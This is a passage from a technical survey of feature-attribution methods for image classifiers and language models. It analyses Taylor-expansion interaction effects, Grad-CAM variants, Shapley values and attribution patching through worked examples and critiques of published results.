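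## Interactions that first-order terms leave out

Gradient times activation describes a head by its slopes at a single point. If two features interact, the slope for each depends on the value of the other, and one slope per feature can't show this. A Taylor expansion separates out these interactions by writing the score as a sum of terms that each contain one or more features.

### Independent and interaction effects

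For two features and a baseline of zero, the expansion begins

$$f(x) = f(0) + \big(f_1x_1 + f_2x_2\big) + \tfrac12\big(f_{11}x_1^2 + f_{22}x_2^2\big) + f_{12}\,x_1x_2 + \dots,$$

where the subscripts stand for derivatives at the baseline. The terms in the first bracket are the first-order terms. Those in the second bracket are of higher order, but each still contains only one feature. The term with $x_1x_2$ is an interaction, and it disappears if either feature is zero.

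Deng and colleagues add up all terms that contain only feature i and call the sum its independent effect, ψ(i). The terms that contain exactly the features in a set S add up to the interaction effect J(S). The score is then

$$f(x) = f(b) + \sum_i \psi(i) + \sum_{|S|>1} J(S),$$

with b as the baseline. Their example is a classifier for study rooms:

$$f = 3\,\text{book} + 2\,\text{desk}\cdot\text{lamp}\cdot\text{book}.$$

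Each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is not. When all three objects are present, the score is 5, with 3 coming from the book alone and 2 from an interaction among all three.

ReLU networks have no Taylor expansion at the points where a ReLU switches on or off, so Deng and colleagues reason about a smooth approximation of the ReLU instead. But they also prove that J(S) equals the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that requires no derivatives. For two features it is

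$$J(\{1,2\}) = f(x_1,x_2) - f(x_1,0) - f(0,x_2) + f(0,0).$$

We can calculate the interaction effect for any head by running it with and without each feature. The previous section described a head that computes the smaller of two pooled features. When the features are 1 and 3, the head's score is 1 with both present and 0 with either or both removed, so the entire score is an interaction effect.

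### How the methods divide the effects

Every attribution method has to turn these effects into one number per feature. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, covered seven methods, and the 2023 paper extends the analysis to fourteen. It writes the attribution of feature i as

$$a_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\psi(j) + \sum_{|S|>1} w_{iS}\,J(S)$$

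and locates the essential difference between the methods in the weights. Occlusion gives a feature its own independent effect plus the whole of every interaction it takes part in. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features involved. Integrated gradients divides it according to the powers with which the features appear.

For the study room, the methods give:

| Method | Book | Desk | Lamp | Sum |
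|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Occlusion | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Gradient times value, gradient at zero | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gradient times value, gradient at the input | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Deng and colleagues judge the methods by three principles:

- **Low approximation error:** the method should account for almost all terms of the expansion.
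- **No allocation to unrelated features:** an effect should go only to the features that cause it.
- **Complete allocation:** the shares of each effect should add up to that effect.

Occlusion violates complete allocation because it credits the full interaction of 2 to each of the three objects. Occluding whole patches also violates the second principle, since every pixel in a patch gets credit for the effects of its neighbors. Gradient times input, ε-LRP and Grad-CAM fail on approximation error because, in Deng and colleagues' analysis, they account for only first-order terms. Deng and colleagues say these three methods satisfy complete allocation. That makes sense only if the principle is limited to the terms a method uses, because in their analysis the methods allocate no part of any interaction.

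Two years earlier, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* had reached the opposite conclusion about Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM met all three of its principles (low approximation error, correct assignment of terms and an unbiased baseline), while gradient times input met none. According to the paper, this was because Grad-CAM explains only the head, which a linear function can approximate much more easily than a whole network.

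The error of the first-order approximation depends on the network's head. A ResNet's head has no higher-order terms, so the error is zero. For a head with several nonlinear layers, the error has to be measured.

The 2021 paper's third principle also fits feature maps badly. Under it, a baseline is unbiased if all features are about equally far from it, because with a black baseline a white pixel can get a large attribution and a black one gets none. For feature maps, zero is a meaningful baseline, so a small attribution for a channel close to zero is reasonable. Yet Grad-CAM should fail by this definition, since some pooled features are much further from zero than others.

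### The choice of expansion point

The last two rows of the table apply the same formula with gradients taken at different points. At the zero baseline, the gradient is (3, 0, 0), because a desk makes no difference in an empty room. At the input, where all three objects are present, it is (5, 2, 2). Software for gradient times input always uses the gradient at the input, since the backward pass starts from the actual image.

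The claim that gradient times input keeps only independent effects is therefore false if "independent" is used as Deng and colleagues define it. They define these effects through derivatives at the baseline, while their appendix proof for gradient times input expands the function at the input. The proof is correct for that expansion, but its first-order terms are not the independent effects defined in the main text, which would be 3, 0 and 0.

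The power rule gives the actual weights. Consider a term of the expansion at zero, such as $c\,x_1^2x_2$. Multiplying its derivative with respect to $x_1$ by $x_1$ gives twice the term, and doing the same for $x_2$ gives the term once. In general, gradient times input gives feature i

$$a_i = \sum_\kappa \kappa_i\, I(\kappa),$$

where I(κ) is a term of the expansion and $\kappa_i$ is the power of $x_i$ in it. A term whose powers add up to K therefore enters the total K times. In the study room, the 3 counts once and the 2 counts three times, which makes 9. Far from ignoring interactions, gradient times input counts them too often.

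We can see the same thing by expanding at the input. If Δ stands for the change in each variable, then

$$f = 5 + 5\Delta_b + 2\Delta_d + 2\Delta_l + 2(\Delta_b\Delta_d + \Delta_b\Delta_l + \Delta_d\Delta_l) + 2\Delta_b\Delta_d\Delta_l.$$

Removing all three objects sets each Δ to −1. The first-order terms predict a drop of 9. The pairwise terms reduce the drop by 6 and the last term increases it by 2, which leaves the correct drop of 5. In this example, the terms that the first-order account leaves out correct for the overlap.

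Whether an effect counts as an interaction therefore depends on the expansion point. The 2021 paper expands every method at the input and classifies occlusion as a method without interactions. In this expansion, removing the book changes only $\Delta_b$, so every product of two changes is zero. The 2023 paper expands at the baseline and finds that occlusion includes every interaction in full. The book's attribution of 5 then consists of its independent effect of 3 and the interaction of 2. Both descriptions are correct, and the attributions are 5, 2 and 2 in either case.

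The proof for Grad-CAM in the 2023 paper relies on the one for gradient times input, but here the expansion point makes no difference because the linear model g(F) has fixed slopes. The model contains no interactions by construction, though the head may still have them. If the book, desk and lamp were pooled features with values of 1, the slopes at the image would be 5, 2 and 2, and g(F) would be 9 although the score is 5, because the slopes include the interaction once for each feature involved.

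### Dividing an interaction

Integrated gradients corrects the multiple counting. At a fraction t of the way from zero to the input, the gradient of a term of order K is $t^{K-1}$ times its gradient at the input. The average of $t^{K-1}$ over the path is 1/K, so feature i receives the share

$$\frac{\kappa_i}{K}\,I(\kappa)$$

of each term, and the shares add up to the whole term. The Shapley value gives 1/|S| instead, where |S| is the number of features in the term. In its average over all orders, a term contributes only when the last of its features arrives, and each feature is last equally often. The two methods agree in the study room because all powers are 1.

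They can differ greatly when the powers are unequal. The 2021 paper considers

$$f = x_1x_2^2 + x_1^3x_2 + x_1^2x_2x_3^2$$

at the point (10, 2, 1), where the score is 2,240. Integrated gradients assigns 1,593.3 to $x_1$ and 566.7 to $x_2$. The Shapley value assigns 1,086.7 to each.

Integrated gradients divides the credit for an interaction according to the variables' powers, not their values. For $f = x_1^3x_2$ at (1, 10), it gives 7.5 to $x_1$ and 2.5 to $x_2$, although $x_2$ is ten times as large. This conflicts with the paper's argument that integrated gradients suits partners in an investment, because those who pay in more deserve a higher return, while the Shapley value suits neighboring pixels, because a brighter pixel doesn't deserve more credit. The 2023 paper repeats the point about pixels. Both methods give zero to a pixel that equals the baseline, so switching to the Shapley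 value doesn't help black pixels when the baseline is black.

A stronger practical argument for integrated gradients is that it is still feasible to compute for the 2,048 channels of a ResNet-50. Exact Shapley values for $n$ features require the score for all $2^n$ subsets, which is impossible with that many channels.

### Early tests of the framework

The 2021 paper mentions experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on ImageNet. It states that methods that followed more of the principles performed better, but gives no results.

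In the 2023 paper, Deng and colleagues first compared the attributions from seven methods with values calculated from their formulas, using only first- and second-order terms. For a small sigmoid network trained on MNIST, the average error was exactly zero for gradient times input. Among the other methods, it ranged from 0.82 percent for integrated gradients to 2.69 percent for an occlusion method that averages over several baselines.

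This test was easy to pass because the baseline was the input plus random noise, and two orders are often enough close to the input. The result is therefore weak evidence about a baseline of zero. The exact zero for gradient times input also suggests that the same gradient was used on both sides of the comparison, because a second-order polynomial was also tested, and its gradient differs between the baseline and the input.

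Deng and colleagues then related the number of principles each method satisfied to two existing measures. On MNIST, methods that satisfied all three usually predicted the effect of removing square patches better than the others. On ImageNet, with VGG-16 and VGG-19, these methods' highest-ranked pixels fell inside the object's bounding box slightly more often on average. They caution that good results on either measure don't establish that a method allocates interactions faithfully.

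### Shapley values for positions in a feature map

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) makes the Shapley value practical to compute for heat maps by replacing the head with a Taylor approximation. The "players" are the positions of the feature map, each consisting of the activations of all channels there. A position is absent when these activations are zero.

In the first-order version, adding position j changes the estimated score by the sum over channels of gradient times activation at j, regardless of which other positions are already included. The average change over all orders of adding positions is therefore the same sum, which is the value of HiResCAM at j before its ReLU. This is the first half of Cai's Theorem 1. The second half only classifies Grad-CAM as a type of explainer that Cai defines by the averaging of gradients.

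The connection to the Shapley value is weaker than it appears. A first-order approximation has no interactions to divide, so every reasonable rule for dividing them would give the same result. Cai also writes that the values add up to the difference between the score and the score of an empty map. Exact Shapley values always do, but the first-order estimates for the study room add up to 9 instead of 5.

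Cai's new method, ShapleyCAM, adds the second-order terms. Writing G for the gradient and H for the matrix of second derivatives, both at the actual activations A, the weights become

$$W = G - \tfrac12 HA.$$

The factor is ½ because any other position is already present in half of the orders. If the second derivatives are constant, W is the gradient halfway between zero and A. ShapleyCAM averages these weights over each channel, as Grad-CAM does, while the variant ShapleyCAM-H uses them without averaging.

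For the three objects in the study room, the formula subtracts 2 from each entry of the gradient (5, 2, 2), which gives (3, 0, 0). The new sum of 3 is closer to 5 than the original sum of 9, but it is too low. A second-order expansion can't fully represent this interaction, which involves three features at once.

The calculation takes little compute because it needs only the product HA, which takes one extra backward pass, and not the whole matrix H. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM took 30 minutes and ShapleyCAM took 40. ScoreCAM, which runs the network once per channel, took more than 32 hours.

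### Why the second-order term vanishes in a ReLU head

The correction is zero at almost every image for a head made of weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling. Such a head is linear in a small region around the image unless a ReLU has an input of exactly zero or a max-pooling window has a tie. The gradient is constant within this region, so H = 0, W = G, and ShapleyCAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM.

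A ReLU head can have interactions even where its second derivatives are all zero. For example, the minimum of two features has an interaction effect of 1 at (1, 3), but its second derivatives there are all zero. Interactions in a ReLU head come from ReLUs that switch on or off between the baseline and the image, and derivatives at the image don't capture a switch further away. A second-order term can help only if part of the calculation is smooth and curved, such as GELU, LayerNorm or the softmax.

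### Which score to differentiate

Cai's calculation does include the softmax. Instead of the class score, it uses

$$U = y_c + \ln p_c,$$

which Cai calls ReST. It is a compromise between explaining the score and explaining the probability. If $E_c$ is the Grad-CAM map for the score of class c, before the ReLU, then the map for its probability is

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c\sum_{d\neq c} p_d\,(E_c - E_d).$$

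Computing the map for the probability $p_c$ of class $c$ subtracts the maps of competing classes. For a photograph with a tiger cat and a boxer, the ordinary map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the boxer, but the map for the probability didn't. If $p_c$ is close to 1, however, all the other probabilities are close to zero and the map vanishes. It vanished for a picture of an axolotl that a ResNet-18 recognized with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$.

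The map for ReST is

$$E_c^{\text{ReST}} = E_c + \sum_{d\neq c} p_d\,(E_c - E_d).$$

It can't vanish in this way, because the ordinary map $E_c$ remains. But for a confident prediction the sum is nearly zero, so the subtraction of other classes is lost here too. The log-odds $\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$ would keep this subtraction, because their map weights each difference $E_c - E_d$ by $p_d/(1-p_c)$, and these weights add up to 1 however confident the network is.

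The second-order correction has the same weakness. With a ReLU head, all curvature in ReST comes from the softmax, and differentiating it twice gives position j the correction

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(r_d,\, r_{dj}).$$

Here $r_{dj}$ is the HiResCAM value of position j for the score of class d, and $r_d$ is the sum of these values over all positions. The covariance is over the classes, weighted by their probabilities, so it is nearly zero when one class has nearly all the probability.

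Suppose a linear head without biases distinguishes two classes, and two identical positions supply the whole score of the first class while the second class has a score of zero. Each position then receives:

| Score of the first class | First-order | Second-order | Exact Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.35 |

The correction recovers most of the gap in the uncertain case but almost none in the confident case. In both cases it accounts only for competition between classes, because the head is linear.

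Cai's results fit this picture. The main measure, ADCC, is the harmonic mean of three quantities that reward a map if the network stays confident when it sees only the highlighted regions, if the map stays similar on that masked image, and if the highlighted area is small. All methods used ReST, the last feature maps and the class that the network predicted:

| Network | Random weights | Grad-CAM | ShapleyCAM |
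|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 45.36 | 77.10 | 77.22 |
| ResNet-50 | 48.77 | 78.64 | 78.77 |
| ResNet-101 | 50.63 | 78.98 | 79.11 |
| ResNet-152 | 51.33 | 79.24 | 79.36 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 50.25 | 76.39 | 76.52 |
| MobileNetV2 | 46.12 | 76.49 | 76.64 |

ShapleyCAM scores higher on all six networks, but only by 0.12 to 0.15 points. These networks average their last feature maps and apply one linear layer, so the entire difference comes from the softmax. Most of the difference reflects slightly smaller highlighted areas. The drop in confidence hardly changed, from 18.73 to 18.71 percent for ResNet-18 and from 13.84 to 13.85 percent for ResNet-50.

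ADCC is also an unreliable measure of whether a map shows Shapley values. Cai argues that a ReLU should come after the sum over channels, because only the sum is a position's Shapley value, and criticizes a variant of HiResCAM that applies a ReLU to each product before summing. On VGG-16, that variant had a higher ADCC score than HiResCAM (79.60 versus 78.39).

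## Whether attributions predict the effect of removing a feature

Cai's scores come from running the whole network on masked images. We check the attributions more directly by setting one channel to its baseline, rerunning only the head and recording how far the class score falls. If the first-order account is right, the drop matches the channel's attribution.

### The removal test

For channel k with baseline map $\bar A^k$, the first-order estimate is

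$$a_k = \sum_{i,j} G^k_{ij}\,(A^k_{ij} - \bar A^k_{ij}),$$

and the removal effect is

$$r_k = y(A) - y(A \text{ with } A^k \text{ replaced by } \bar A^k).$$

When the baseline is zero, $a_k$ is the sum of gradient times activation over the channel. In a ResNet's last layer, $a_k$ and $r_k$ both equal $w_k$ times the change in the pooled feature for any baseline, but they can differ in networks with other heads.

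Besides zero, researchers use two main baselines. One is the channel's mean over a data set, so a channel that is equally active in every image gets an attribution close to zero. The other is the channel's map from a second image, which gives the channel's contribution to the difference between the two images' scores.

The baseline also determines the size of the step, and the estimate gets worse as the step grows. For a smooth head with one feature F and a step of size d,

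$$y(F) - y(F-d) = y'(F)\,d - \tfrac12\,y''(\xi)\,d^2,$$

where ξ lies somewhere between F − d and F. The first term on the right is the estimate and the second is its error. Halving the step divides the error by about four. A ReLU head behaves differently, because the estimate is exact until some ReLU switches and can be wrong from there on. For two heads at F = 2:

| Baseline | 3 ReLU(F − 1): estimated | Measured | F²: estimated | Measured |
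|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 4 |

Replacing a channel's activation with its mean, or with its value from another image, often changes it less than setting it to zero, which tends to make the first-order estimate more accurate. The exception is a channel that is inactive in this image but strongly active in the other, since setting it to zero changes nothing and swapping in the other image's value changes it a lot.

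### A complete attribution that fails the test

Suppose the score is the larger of two pooled features, y = max(F¹, F²), and the features are 3 and 2. The score is 3 and the gradient is (1, 0), so gradient times value assigns 3 to the first feature and 0 to the second. These attributions add up to the score, but removing the first feature lowers the score only to 2, a drop of 1 rather than the attributed 3.

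Integrated gradients does no better. The first feature is larger along the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 2), so the gradient stays at (1, 0) and the attributions are 3 and 0. The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders of adding the features. The first feature adds 3 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, an average of 2. The second feature adds 2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, an average of 1.

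| | F¹ | F² | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times value | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Measured removal effect | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No complete method can match the removal effects here, because its attributions must add up to 3 and the removal effects add up to 1. The interaction effect of the two features is 3 − 3 − 2 + 0 = −2. It is negative because the features are redundant, meaning that each can partly replace the other. When the score requires both features, as with the minimum of two features, the interaction is positive and the removal effects add up to more than the score.

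The gradient's accuracy here also depends on how much the feature changes. Lowering the first feature from 3 to 2.5 lowers the score by 0.5, as the gradient predicts. The prediction fails only when the first feature drops below 2, where the second feature becomes the larger one.

Redundancy also limits the removal test. At (3, 3), removing either feature alone leaves the score at 3, but removing both lowers it to 0, so someone who removes one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters.

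### Removing single channels from VGG-16

Fu and colleagues call agreement with the removal test "sensitivity". When they derived XGrad-CAM, they ignored how removing one channel changes the terms of the others, and by their formulas this omitted part is exactly $r_k - a_k$ for a baseline of zero. They measured its size relative to the removal effects,

$$\frac{\sum_k |r_k - a_k|}{\sum_k |r_k|},$$

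in the same five networks as the bias remainder. The average was small in all of them. For Inception-v3 and ResNet-101 this is no evidence, since a linear head makes the gap zero by construction. AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 have several fully connected layers, so their small gaps are real findings.

For VGG-16, Fu and colleagues also compared four methods. One was Ablation-CAM, which Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, proposed as an alternative to gradients. It sets each channel to zero in turn and uses the fall in the score as the channel's weight. Fu and colleagues divided this fall by the channel's total activation, so that the channel's values in the map add up to its removal effect. Another was Grad-CAM++, an earlier variant of Grad-CAM that keeps only the positive gradients and takes a weighted sum of them. The last two columns of the table come from tests on whole images:

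| Method | Error in predicting removal effects | Gap between map total and score | Fall in confidence after masking | People naming the right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 31.3% | 30.3% | 46.9% | 71% |
| Grad-CAM++ | far above 100% | far above 100% | 49.4% | 31% |
| Ablation-CAM | 0 | 14.5% | 48.4% | 70% |
| XGrad-CAM | 8.5% | 5.1% | 49.1% | 70% |

Ablation-CAM's error is zero by definition. XGrad-CAM gives each channel the same total as gradient times activation, so its 8.5 percent error is the error of the first-order estimate itself. Grad-CAM's error is much larger, mainly because it averages the gradients over positions. The gradient therefore predicts the effect of removing a single channel in the last layer of VGG-16 well if each neuron keeps its own gradient.

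A likely reason is that one channel is a small part of the head's input. VGG-16 has 512 channels at this point, so removing one usually changes the sum inside each later unit only a little, and few ReLUs switch on or off. Removing a large group of channels would change the input more, and the experiment did not test this.

The 8.5 percent figure also mostly reflects channels with large effects. If removing a channel has an effect of 0.01 and the estimate is 0.03, the estimate is wrong by 200 percent but hardly changes the total. Fu and colleagues found such mismatches, mostly in channels whose removal barely alters the score, and dismissed them as having little influence on the heat map. That is reasonable for a heat map, but these errors are a problem for anyone trying to learn which minor channels matter.

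The 14.5 percent gap for Ablation-CAM shows the same conflict as the maximum of two features. Ablation-CAM's values are the true removal effects, but they add up to the score less accurately than XGrad-CAM's estimates. Interactions between channels or a nonzero score when all channels are zero could explain this, but the published numbers don't separate the two explanations.

Ablation-CAM is more accurate than XGrad-CAM but slower, taking 0.735 seconds per image instead of 0.021, because it runs the head separately for every channel.

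### Averaging over many removals

Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, instead sought each channel's Shapley value, treating the channel as a player that is either present or set to zero. They estimated these values by adding the channels in 10,000 random orders, which for VGG-16 requires computing about five million marginal effects per image.

LIFT-CAM approximates the channels' Shapley values with one backward pass. It uses DeepLIFT, which replaces the slope of each nonlinearity with the ratio of its change in output to its change in input, both measured from the baseline. The channels' contributions add up to the difference between the original score and the score with all channels set to zero. If the head is linear, these contributions are the exact Shapley values.

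Jung and Oh compared the channel weights of six methods with the sampled Shapley values on 500 images from each of three data sets. The measure was the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional:

| Method | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 0.918 | 0.924 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 0.888 | 0.908 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 0.404 | 0.441 |
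| XGrad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.327 | 0.350 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.385 | 0.329 | 0.412 |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 0.181 | 0.157 |

Jung and Oh conclude that the last four methods in the table cannot approximate Shapley values. For Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM the comparison is unfair, because it compares weights, which are slopes, with Shapley values, which are contributions. For example, a linear head with weights 1 and 1 and pooled features 4 and 0.5 has contributions of 4 and 0.5. The cosine between its weights and contributions is only 0.79, even though Grad-CAM is exact for this head. A fair comparison would first multiply each weight by the channel's total activation. For XGrad-CAM, that product is the estimate that came within 8.5 percent of the removal effects.

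Ablation-CAM's row is more informative because its weights are proportional to the removal effects. On ImageNet, removing each channel from the full set gives nearly the same relative values as averaging its effect over all orders, which suggests that the channels interact little at this depth. The lower values for the other two data sets allow for more interaction. Even a fairly high cosine is compatible with substantial redundancy. In the example with the maximum, the removal effects (1, 0) and the Shapley values (2, 1) have a cosine of 0.89, about the same as Ablation-CAM's value on PASCAL VOC.

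DeepLIFT doesn't resolve this redundancy either. For the maximum at (3, 2), it gives 3 and 0, like the gradient. It improves on the gradient in cases such as 3 ReLU(F − 1). As F goes from 0 to 2, the ratio of the change in output to the change in F is 1.5, so DeepLIFT gives the correct contribution of 3.

Another weakness of LIFT-CAM is that its heat maps count activations twice, because it multiplies each feature map by the channel's contribution, which already includes the activation. In the earlier two-channel example, channel 1 contributes 2 and has an activation of 4 at the first position, so it adds 8 to the heat map there. Doubling the channel's activations and halving its weight would raise this to 16, even though the class score would stay the same. The original Ablation-CAM has the same problem, because it divides the fall in the score by the score rather than by the channel's activation.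 The version that Fu and colleagues used avoids this problem.

### What masking pictures can miss

Most comparisons of these methods mask the picture instead of removing features. In preservation tests, the network sees only the highlighted regions, and a good map should keep its confidence high. In deletion tests, the highlighted regions disappear, and confidence should fall. Desai and Ramaswamy used a preservation test on the ImageNet validation set, keeping the same share of pixels for each method. Their supplement gives the average fall in confidence, in percent, where lower is better:

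| Network | Pixels kept | Grad-CAM | Ablation-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 31.70 | 31.01 |
| VGG-16 | 30% | 43.36 | 38.85 |
| VGG-16 | 50% | 40.28 | 34.45 |
| AlexNet | 20% | 80.65 | 76.38 |
| AlexNet | 30% | 81.32 | 77.19 |
| AlexNet | 50% | 80.42 | 76.62 |

The methods perform almost equally on ResNet-50, whose head is linear, and differ more on the networks with several fully connected layers, which fits the theory. The small difference on ResNet-50 probably arises because the original Ablation-CAM counts the activation twice. With Fu and colleagues' version, the two maps would be identical.

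The AlexNet rows also show a problem with the test. AlexNet's confidence falls by about as much when half the picture is left visible as when only a fifth is. Desai and Ramaswamy attribute this to AlexNet's poor generalization. If they are right, much of the fall comes from AlexNet's poor performance on masked pictures rather than from the loss of the evidence that the mask removed.

A map can also score better because it covers more of the picture or has larger values. Desai and Ramaswamy point out that earlier tests favored Grad-CAM++ because of its wider coverage. When they kept the top 20 percent of pixels for both methods on VGG-16, confidence fell by 61.33 percent with Grad-CAM++ and by 41.52 percent with Ablation-CAM. Jung and Oh acknowledge that their own three main measures favor maps with large values. In one of these, a preservation test on PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM++ almost matched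 LIFT-CAM, with an average fall in confidence of 17.20 percent against 17.15, although its weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.329 with the Shapley values.

They therefore repeated the comparison on 1,000 ImageNet images, using maps that only rank the pixels. As pixels were restored in order of rank, the network's confidence averaged 0.471 for LIFT-CAM, 0.469 for Ablation-CAM and 0.443 for Grad-CAM. LIFT-CAM's lead over Ablation-CAM almost disappeared.

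Deletion tests can also reward maps that highlight the wrong class. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, Grad-CAM++ caused the largest fall in confidence but predicted removal effects worst, and people could rarely tell from its maps which of two classes it was explaining. This problem is hard to see in the ImageNet test, as it was in the localization test, because most of the pictures show objects of only one class. On a ResNet-50, Cai found that removing the highlighted regions lowered confidence by almost the same amount for Grad-CAM++ (43.60 percent) and Grad-CAM (43.82 percent). Yet one of the maps in Cai's example of a problematic explanation is Grad-CAM++'s map for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, on a photograph of a cat and a dog.

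The largest reported gains come from *Libra-CAM* (Lee and Han, 2022), which optimizes its maps for the test. It starts from a first-order estimate, multiplying the gradient of the class probability by the difference between the image's activations and those of a reference image for which the network gives the class a probability below 0.0001. It repeats this for many reference images and averages the resulting maps.

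Lee and Han prove that, for any smooth function, the approximation error goes to zero as the baseline moves from the reference towards the image. The change that the method estimates also goes to zero. However, the map uses the direction of the full step to the reference, and the theorem doesn't limit the error for the full step.

That error can be huge for probabilities. Suppose a linear head separates two classes, and one leads the other by 10 points in the image but trails by 10 in the reference. Its probability falls from 0.99995 in the image to 0.00005 in the reference. The slope at the image is 0.000045 per point, so the first-order estimate of the fall over 20 points is only 0.0009. Rescaling the map hides this error because it keeps the pattern and discards the size. With two classes and a linear head, the pattern is correct, but the values do not predict what happens when a feature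 changes.

Two further steps turn the estimates into the final map. Lee and Han mask the image with the map from each reference and keep only the references whose maps give the class an unusually high probability. They then try ten thresholds for the averaged map and choose the one that gives the highest probability. A single summary measure of the preservation tests on ImageNet, where higher is better, shows what each step adds:

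| Version | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Without references | 0.173 | 0.158 |
| With references | 0.180 | 0.176 |
| With selected references | 0.224 | 0.223 |
| With selected references and threshold | 0.273 | 0.267 |

Most of the improvement comes from the two selection steps, and little comes from the references. But both steps choose the map by the probability of the masked image, which is also what the test measures. The final version lowers the average fall in probability on a ResNet-50 to 3.4 percent, compared with 10.0 percent for Grad-CAM. This shows that it is good at finding regions the network recognizes on their own, but not that the linear approximation predicts removal effects more accurately.

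### Pruning channels by their estimated effect

Researchers who want smaller and faster networks have tested the first-order estimate more directly than most work on explanations. They prune a network by permanently removing the channels that matter least for its training loss, the number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2017), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, estimated the change in the loss C from removing channel k as

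$$\Theta_k = \left|\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial C}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}\right|.$$

Apart from the absolute value and the factor 1/Z, this is gradient times activation summed over the channel, with the loss in place of the class score. They averaged it over many images and compared the resulting ranking of channels with an "oracle" ranking, obtained by removing each channel in turn and measuring the loss.

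In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues squared the estimated change instead of taking its absolute value. For modern networks trained on ImageNet, they reported a correlation above 93 percent between their estimates and a reliable measure of the true importance. Removing 30 percent of a ResNet-101's parameters this way reduced computation by 40 percent and accuracy by 0.02 percentage points.

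This evidence covers hidden layers throughout the network, where a linear head can't explain why the estimates work. But pruning is easier than explaining a single classification. Averaging over images lets errors for single images cancel, and taking the absolute value or square discards the sign, which an explanation needs to include. A correlation can also be high even if every estimate is too large by the same factor. Pruning usually proceeds in small rounds with further training in between, so the estimates don't have to predict the joint effect of removing a third of the network.

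### Attribution patching in language models

Language models provide a harder test because many more nonlinear steps can separate a component from the output. Researchers often study them with activation patching, in which they run the model on one prompt, replace one component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and measure how the output changes. This is the removal test with the second prompt's activation as the baseline, and it takes a separate run for every component.

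*Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) estimates the effect of changing each activation to first order, by multiplying the change by the gradient. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all components. Nanda found that the estimates worked well for small parts of the model, such as the output of a single attention head, which moves information between words. They worked badly for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

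Replacing the whole residual stream is a large change, which makes a first-order estimate of its effect less accurate. Normalization adds to the error. The gradient of LayerNorm is zero along any change that only rescales the features, so the estimated effect of removing most of the stream can be close to zero.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, identified two ways attribution patching overlooks important components. The first is saturation. An attention head uses a softmax to decide which earlier words to read from, and when it puts nearly all its weight on one word, the softmax's slope is close to zero. Swapping in activations from another prompt can still move the weight to a different word. The gradient fails on the two-class probability above for the same reason. They correct for saturation by recalculating the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the steps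 after it.

The second is cancellation, which occurs when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4, the total is 1, and a 25 percent error in the indirect effect alone can reduce the estimated total to zero. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass several times, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, and average the absolute values of the results. A component then gets a high score even if its effects cancel in the ordinary gradient. Because this score uses absolute values, it no longer predicts the effect of removing the component, but it helps find candidates for actual patching.

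*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) later changed the backward pass itself, replacing the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which among other things hold the normalization scale fixed. The method takes the same amount of computation as ordinary attribution patching. On sentences in which the model must predict who receives something, the correlation with activation patching for the outputs of GPT-2 Large's multilayer perceptrons (the fully connected parts of each layer) was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

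The near-zero correlation shows that the good results from the last layer of VGG-16 may not hold elsewhere. But it comes from one type of component in one model on one task, and Nanda found much better results for single attention heads. RelP's coefficients describe a modified backward pass, so its high correlation doesn't mean that the model is nearly linear. That correlation is an empirical finding and would need to be checked again for another model or baseline.

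Across both fields, first-order estimates are most accurate when the feature is a small part of what the next layers receive, few nonlinear steps follow it, and no other feature can take its place. Accuracy doesn't depend on depth alone, since pruning estimates also work in the middle of a network and max pooling can produce redundancy near its end. When there is enough compute to remove some features individually, a practical compromise is to rank all features by gradient and then measure the effect of removing the top candidates. This reveals which of their effects the gradient overestimated. To check for important components that the gradient ranked too low, Kramár and colleagues also patch a random sample of the remaining ones, which lets them bound the probability that they have missed one.

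## Which explanations the linear account can support

Even when attributions are exact for the head, they don't by themselves establish that a certain visual pattern mattered, that the network used the highlighted part of the picture, or that changing a feature would affect the score in the same way on other inputs. People usually read a list of channel contributions or a heat map to draw conclusions like these, not just to learn how the head added up a score.

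### From channels to visual patterns

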